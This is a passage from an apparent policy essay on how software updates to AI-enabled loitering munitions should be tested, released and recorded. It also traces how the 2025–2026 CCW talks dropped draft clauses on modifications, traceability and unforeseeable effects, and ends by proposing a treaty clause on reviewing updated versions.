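Target type is the hardest limit to enforce without relying on the software. The munition's seeker cannot find a bus, which emits no radar signals, but it receives signals from civilian harbour radars as well as military ones. If the munition also has a camera like the Mini Harpy's, an update could add vehicles to its targets. Bode and Watts recommend keeping machine learning out of loitering munitions' targeting altogether. That would remove the risk that retraining changes the targets without anyone noticing, but the munition would lose a quick way to adapt to new enemy radars. If the munition keeps its trained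 model, a commander can still choose a search area with no civilian radars in or near it. This protects civilians from the model's mistakes for as long as the munition stays in that area.

A munition with a single warhead can attack only once, so the commander limits the number of attacks by deciding how many munitions to launch. But crews can reload drones that drop a bomb and return, so commanders would have to limit the number of bombs or flights.

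### Releasing version 1.5

Suppose version 1.5 recognises the enemy's new radar and makes fewer mistakes about weather radars, but sometimes attacks civilian harbour radars. Lawyers have approved it for use away from ports, and the armed force has 400 munitions to update. Public accounts of the war in Ukraine contain little about how units handle such updates, so the procedure here is a proposal rather than a description of current practice.

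The developers and testers should first write a one-page notice that a commander can understand. It might read: "Version 1.5 attacks the new radar. It may also attack civilian harbour radars, so keep search areas at least 10 km from ports. The search time and veto window are unchanged." Without this notice, or with just a technical note about "improved classifier performance", a commander who knows only version 1.0 may well include a harbour in the search area.

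Operators then need training on the differences. CSIS found that people can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, so a session on harbour radars need not take long. But a short course may teach people how to operate the weapon without teaching them when it makes mistakes. If units skip the training, operators will keep watching for the old mistakes with weather radars.

The armed force should next install version 1.5 on a small number of munitions, say 20. If a hidden fault causes a wrongful strike in one flight out of 20, the expected number of such strikes is one, compared with 20 if all 400 munitions had the new version. Twenty flights have a 64% chance of revealing a fault that common (1 − 0.95²⁰), but only an 18% chance of revealing one that occurs in 1 flight out of 100. A small first deployment therefore limits the damage from serious faults but is unlikely to reveal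 rare ones. Inland flights also cannot reveal problems with harbours, so crews should fly some munitions with dummy warheads near a friendly port.

Somebody has to examine what these munitions attacked before the other 380 get the update. Otherwise the armed force learns nothing from delaying the release.

The ground station should record each munition's serial number, software version, target data and limits before launch, because the munition will destroy its own records. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Wreckage won't always help either, because Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to prevent copying. Investigators could read the computer from Zaporizhzhia only because it was unencrypted. If a munition hits a harbour radar while half the stock runs version 1.0 and half runs 1.5, an armed force without launch records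 can't tell which version to withdraw, so it must ground all its munitions or risk another strike.

Finally, units need to be able to return to version 1.0. They must keep a copy of the software and its target data, check that it still works with the current ground station, and practise installing it. Otherwise, if version 1.5 fails, they will have to choose between a faulty munition and none. Version 1.0 cannot recognise the new radar and still makes the old mistakes about weather radars, so operators also need a notice and a refresher for that version.

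### Dependence on the supplier

An armed force can follow this procedure only if it controls which software version its weapons run. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that a joint venture has an order to supply Ukraine with thousands of heavy AI-enabled drones that use proprietary hardware and software from Auterion, an American company. A customer who cannot change such software depends on the supplier for urgent fixes, and perhaps for access to old versions. If the supplier goes bankrupt or falls out with the government, the weapons may keep flying but fall behind the enemy's countermeasures.

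A supplier may also control where a system works. Kostiuk and colleagues list "geofencing risks" and dependence on a single provider among the weaknesses of Ukraine's commercial satellite services. Geofencing means switching a service on or off by location. A boundary set by the commander could be a useful limit, but a company that can move the boundary can also disrupt an attack or remove a protection the commander was relying on.

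Contracts can reduce this dependence. The armed force could demand a stored copy of every approved version and the tools to install it. It could also design the munition to accept only updates that carry both the manufacturer's digital signature and its own. Neither the manufacturer nor a unit under time pressure could then change the weapon alone. Stored copies would allow the armed force to return to an old version, but it would also need its own engineers and training data to write a new one.

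### When jamming makes caution costly

Soldiers can reasonably object that these limits suit a slower war. In the Associated Press article *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, Danylo Tsvok, the head of Ukraine's military AI centre, says that Ukraine must decide faster than the enemy and that AI is "about our survival". Russia has about three times Ukraine's manpower, according to the Kyiv Independent, so Ukraine can't easily spare a pilot for every drone. Hills and buildings can also cut a pilot's radio link to a drone, even when nobody is jamming it.

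Adapting slowly also has risks. The American manufacturer Skydio sent Ukraine a drone designed to US military requirements from the early 2010s. It used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming caused many failures. Russia has also had to adapt. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a Ukrainian adviser's warning that these drones can now navigate by stored pictures of the terrain, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam.

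These are good arguments for automating navigation and the final approach, but weaker ones for letting software select targets. A drone that locks on to a truck its pilot has chosen already overcomes much of the jamming problem. Fibre-optic drones avoid it by sending commands along a thin cable, so the pilot can supervise the whole flight. An expert quoted by Euromaidan Press judged them "far more effective than AI-based targeting", which often failed in unusual cases. But the cable makes the drone heavier and slower, and Kostiuk and colleagues put the typical range of Russian fibre-optic drones at 10 to 25 km. Cables would not help much with a munition that searches for radars deep behind the front.

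For the example munition, suppose that jamming breaks the radio link on four flights out of ten. If the munition aborts its attack when the link breaks, the commander loses 40% of the flights, and the enemy learns that jamming protects its radars. If it attacks anyway, the operator has no veto. As a compromise, the commander could allow attacks without a link only within an area of 5 km² and a period of 10 minutes. Area multiplied by time falls from 400 to 50 km²-minutes, and the risk of encountering a civilian radar falls roughly in proportion.

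The single warhead, the fuel limit, a separate timer and the choice of a place without civilian radars still limit the weapon under jamming. Jamming disables the veto and the remote off switch, so commanders who expect it should not treat either as their main safeguard. A position lock works under jamming only if it doesn't need satellites. It might use stored images instead, but the software that compares them with the ground would then need the same protection from updates.

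Most of the release procedure is too quick to be worth skipping, even when an update is urgent. Writing the notice may take an hour, recording a version number takes seconds, and keeping the old software takes almost no effort. Retraining and a small first deployment are a more serious delay because they can take days. A one-week release leaves about three weeks of use if the enemy changes its radars every month, but none if it changes them every week. In the weekly case, the armed force could give operators a short briefing and release version 1.5 at once, but only within the 5 km² and 10-minute limits, and widen those limits once it has the results from the first flights.

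## Writing rules on updates into an international agreement

A government can order its own forces to test every update of the example munition, explain it to crews and show it to lawyers, but only an international agreement could hold other governments to the same practice. In December 2025 the CCW's expert group had a draft with two clauses on weapons that change after they enter service, one on weapons that alter their own missions and the other on modifications that people make. Both clauses were missing from the final report the group adopted on 4 September 2026, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21 that compares the report with a draft from June.

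### The December 2025 draft

The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised between rounds of talks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, left open whether the result would be a treaty. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Six of its provisions matter for updates:

- **Mission parameters:** states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time.
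- **Modifications:** states should review changes that have "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.
- **Life cycle:** states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from development to retirement.
- **Understanding:** states should ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations, through realistic tests and through training for commanders and operators.
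- **Limits:** states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- **Foreseeable effects:** states may not use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as IHL requires.

The clause on mission parameters would have covered a munition that widened its own search area after launch, but not the monthly updates. Engineers write those updates and someone approves their release, which counts as human intervention even if nobody fully understands the retrained model.

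The modifications clause was the one that covered updates, including retraining, which changes how the munition identifies radars, and a larger search area, which changes the effects a commander should anticipate. But it applied only to changes with a significant impact on "existing" weapons, and it did not specify whether "existing" meant the version lawyers had reviewed or the version crews had been using the month before.

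### Objections in January 2026

On 28 January the chair discussed this draft online with observers to the CCW (states outside the convention, international organisations and campaigners). Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that most thought it a good basis for negotiations. A few argued that, because AI systems are continuously updated, the text should specify that changes must lead to new training and technical support. Participants also raised concerns about the word "significantly" in the clause on mission parameters, and a few wanted legal reviews, tests and training to be obligations rather than recommendations.

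The objection to "significantly" is sound, because small steps could also add up within a single flight. If the munition widened its own search area by 4% ten times after launch, the area would grow from 20 to almost 30 km².

The word "significant" also weakened the modifications clause. Suppose three states agree that reviewers must compare each update with version 1.0, but one considers a 10% increase in area significant, another 25% and the third 50%. If each monthly update enlarges the area by 4%, they would review the munition at the third, sixth and eleventh updates respectively.

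The demand for new training is harder to turn into a rule. Under the December draft, a state could have trained its operators once, on version 1.0, and argued that they understood the weapon's limitations. A duty to retrain after every change would close that gap, but it would also cover changes that only correct a spelling mistake. A better rule would require retraining whenever a new version behaves differently in situations the operators may meet, as version 1.5 does near harbours.

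The chair asked delegations not to add new ideas at this stage and to look for solutions that would advance the text. He later changed some of the adjectives himself. On 3 September he told the group that the draft now used "material" throughout, because terms such as "substantially" held "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Lawyers may find "material" more familiar, but like "substantially", it has no number or baseline attached.

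### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

Some governments were never going to accept the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", and by 2025 the rolling text used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking delegations whether this wording acknowledged that people might sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. The new wording lets the amount of control vary, without the minimum for every weapon that "meaningful" suggests. This gave states with missile defences room for weapons that react too fast for a person, while supporters of control kept the words "human judgement and control".

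In the December draft, the chair also moved the phrase from the part restating existing law to the part with measures specific to autonomous weapons. This made it easier to accept for states that deny IHL already contains such a requirement. It may also have made the phrase easier to weaken, since nobody could then accuse states that did so of rewriting IHL.

By then, the meanings of "judgement" and "control" had become fairly clear. 한겨레21 reports that Pakistan had distinguished them for the group in September 2025. Judgement is deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether feasible precautions have been taken. Control is the ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its method or target. On this account, an operator who recognises a harbour radar but cannot veto the attack in time has judgement without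 control.

According to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026), the United States rejected the phrase "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations considered this too weak to protect civilians. Varella, who works for a disarmament campaign, links the refusal to a dispute a few weeks earlier, when the US government penalised the AI company Anthropic for not allowing its model to run fully autonomous weapons. The timing suggests a connection, but the United States had already avoided the phrase for more than a decade.

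For the last session, which began on 31 August, the chair suggested "control and human judgement", in which "human" describes only the judgement. An automatic United Nations transcript of an afternoon session that week records why Israel and Britain supported the change. Israel said that "human judgement and control", read as a single concept, could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. It argued that people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain regards control by a person as only one of several kinds of control that an armed force needs, and wanted human judgement to determine which measures apply.

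Earlier that day Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. According to 한겨레21, Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that feared the new wording would allow "control" to mean control by a machine without people. Greece preferred the old wording but could accept the new one because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that the words "directly or indirectly" in the same paragraph could reduce the human role to something remote or procedural.

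Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore called this impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. That objection is fair for Phalanx but much weaker for a munition that circles for 20 minutes, and a rule could have treated the two differently.

The final report uses "control and human judgement". The states that wanted this word order no longer have to read the text as requiring a person to supervise the weapon. Supporters of human control kept the word "control", which the United States had tried to replace with "care". But when the group closed, Turkey put on record in the United Nations transcript that "control and human judgement" sets no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct human control.

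The order of the words matters for updates. A boundary in the munition's software is a form of control. If an update moves the boundary from 20 to 32 km², the munition is still under control in that sense, but no human has made a judgement about the larger area.

### What disappeared in the last days

On Thursday 3 September, the day before adoption, the chair's draft still included provisions on legal reviews of substantive modifications and on reliability, predictability and traceability. Peru praised them that afternoon, according to another UN transcript. The final report contains none of them, according to 한겨레21. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists no formal session for Friday morning, so delegates probably agreed on the deletions in informal talks, which leave no public transcript.

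한겨레21 lists other deletions since June: the clause on changes to a weapon's targets or mission without human approval, the limit on the number of engagements, and the ban on using weapons with effects that states cannot anticipate and limit.

The states that wanted deletions had explained some of them earlier in the week. Russia, India and Israel found terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" unclear. Turkey argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for weapons to be predictable. A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording and preserving what a weapon received, produced and did so that people can reconstruct it later. Lack of clarity is a reason to define a term, and this definition was usable. Without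 traceability in the text, no international standard calls for an armed force to record which software version a weapon was running when it hit a harbour radar.

Israel objected to the ban on unforeseeable effects and wanted to keep only the part about limiting effects. It argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make foreseeing the weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States thought the ban duplicated another clause, which allows states to use these weapons only in accordance with international law. Austria could not understand the objections, because the ban had long been in the text uncontested and, in Austria's view, fully reflected existing law.

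If Austria is right, removing the ban changes no state's duties. But a commander could have applied the ban's specific wording more easily than a general reminder to obey the law. Someone preparing to launch version 1.12 would have had to ask whether they could anticipate what it would do in that situation.

The chair gave a different reason for removing another clause, which would have kept states from making, acquiring or transferring weapons they cannot use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, but he thought "should" risked watering down existing obligations. The same reasoning could apply to the review of modifications. A state that must already review new weapons under Article 36 might have used a recommendation to review "material" changes as an excuse to ignore smaller ones. The loss of the recommendation matters more for the United States, India, Israel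 and Turkey, which Article 36 does not bind, because it would have been the only international text of its kind for them.

States that wanted stronger rules had warned against this. On 3 September Brazil called further dilution untenable, and Norway said a weaker text would be hard to accept. They joined the consensus the next day anyway. Because all 128 parties must agree, a state content with no text has more bargaining power than one that badly wants a text.

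Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the report does not fully reflect the progress made but is still a sufficient basis for negotiations. Most of the disappointed governments seem to have reached the same conclusion. Norway had already said that later work would have to "debug" and improve the text.

### What the main parties want

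The ICRC told the group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. It therefore wants binding limits on targets, area and time, and objects to presenting them as optional. To show that these limits were modest, it pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration. The lack of a maximum is also a weakness, because a state could raise its area limit a little every month and still comply with the duty to limit the area.

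Two additions that the ICRC proposed in August would handle updates much better. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the others to targeting objects that are military by nature. An update that adds people to the munition's target data would break the first rule whether or not anyone called the change significant. Neither rule would catch a retrained model that is still meant to target only military radars but more often mistakes harbour radars for them.

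Austria wants a binding protocol to the CCW. It led the push for one alongside Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Supporters argue that states wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria described the 3 September draft as a minimum basis and regretted the loss of the clause on manufacturing.

The Stop Killer Robots campaign insists on meaningful human control mainly because nobody can be meaningfully accountable without it, according to its *Statement on Box V* (2026). In March the campaign also told delegates that the central concern of the talks was to keep human decision-making from eroding as weapons become more autonomous. This concern is close to the worry about updates, though the campaign was speaking of autonomy in general.

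Russia maintains that existing IHL already governs these weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) adds that Russia wants the group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. On 3 September it welcomed most of the chair's approach and called its remaining concerns technical. Its main point was that the text should not present something as a legal principle if it isn't one. Turkey opposes using the group's work even as a step towards a binding instrument and wants a document that records where states agree.

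Russia and Turkey are right that international humanitarian law (IHL) already applies to every version of a weapon's software. A commander who launches a weapon running version 1.12 has the same duties as one who launches it with version 1.0. But IHL does not specify who must tell the commander what has changed, how testers should compare versions, or when an update changes a weapon enough to require a new review. States could fill these gaps without changing any rule about whom soldiers may attack, so the claim that existing law is sufficient is weaker for updates than for targeting.

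### The November 2026 Review Conference

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. By the middle of the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The two counts measure different things, so the higher figure does not show that governments changed their positions.

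When the talks ended on 21 November, the parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument, but did not agree that it would be binding. The group is to draft the provisions first and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. It also reports that some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

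The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk. One diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems about right, since the mandate now refers to an instrument and has an end date, but nothing obliges the parties to agree on an instrument by then. Two weeks earlier, the German Bundestag's researchers had judged a binding protocol rather unlikely, and the decision gives little reason to disagree.

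Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW, where no single government could block the text. Such a treaty could contain much stricter rules on updates, but it would probably not bind the United States, Russia or Israel. The real weapons most similar to the munition, the Harpy and Harop, are Israeli.

Software can also change a lot in two years. A munition updated monthly would reach version 1.24 before the group's mandate ends, and if its search area kept growing by 4% a month, that area would reach 51 km².

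### Would the agreed text catch twelve small updates?

The munition's search area grows from 20 to 32 km² over the hypothetical year, and five of the twelve updates also change its trained model or target data. The table traces the December provisions through to September. The deletions from the final report are those 한겨레21 lists, and the table marks what is known only from drafts or transcripts.

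| December 2025 provision | Fate by September 2026 | Would it catch the twelve updates? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon does not significantly change its own mission | Deleted | No, because people make the updates |
| States review modifications with a significant impact | In the 3 September draft (transcript only), then deleted | Some of the retraining, probably; the wider area only if reviewers add the steps together |
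| States do not use weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit | Deleted as a separate rule | Possibly, if a commander noticed that the effects had become unforeseeable |
| States limit targets, time, area and number of engagements | Number of engagements deleted; the other limits probably kept in some form | No, because 32 km² is also a limit |
| Human judgement and control across the life cycle | "Control and human judgement" in the final report; life-cycle wording known only from drafts | Only if states apply it to each version |
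| People understand capabilities and limitations | Softened on 3 September to what people "can" understand (transcript only) | Only if "the weapon" means the current version |

The agreed text would almost certainly not catch the updates. Nothing known to remain in it requires a state to compare version 1.12 with version 1.0, or requires anyone to reassess the weapon after a change. The December draft would have worked better, but mainly for the five updates that changed the model or target data. It was aimed more at weapons that rewrite their own missions than at routine maintenance by people, and the seven updates that only widened the area could have escaped review one at a time.

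The characterization in paragraph 25 might still cover some updates, because it includes components that merely operate together with a weapon. Sari warns in EJIL: Talk! that a state may therefore have to review such components under Article 36, even if they are not weapons themselves. An update to the munition's ground station that lets one operator supervise three munitions could then need a legal review. Sari doubts that this was clearly intended, and a state that objects can read the paragraph more narrowly.

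The group could close most of the gap in 2027 with a short clause such as "States shall compare each modified version with the last version that passed legal review, taking all changes since then together. If the reasons recorded for that approval no longer hold, they shall review the weapon again before using it. They shall inform commanders and operators of changes in its behaviour." This wording avoids the terms "significant", "substantial" and "material". If the first reviewers had recorded that they approved the munition because it searched no more than 20 km², version 1.1 would already need a new review.

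The clause would not constrain states that approve weapons for vague reasons, and since they review their own weapons in secret, outsiders could not check. Some urgent fixes would also need an exception with a deadline. But the clause would not require anyone to supervise a weapon continuously, which was Israel's and Singapore's concern, and it would not change the rules on targeting. The United States already requires lawyers to review modifications of its autonomous weapons, at least under the 2023 directive, so it might accept the content more readily than the binding word "shall". A non-binding version with "should" would be weaker, but it would still give officials in every ministry a common question to ask before they release an update.
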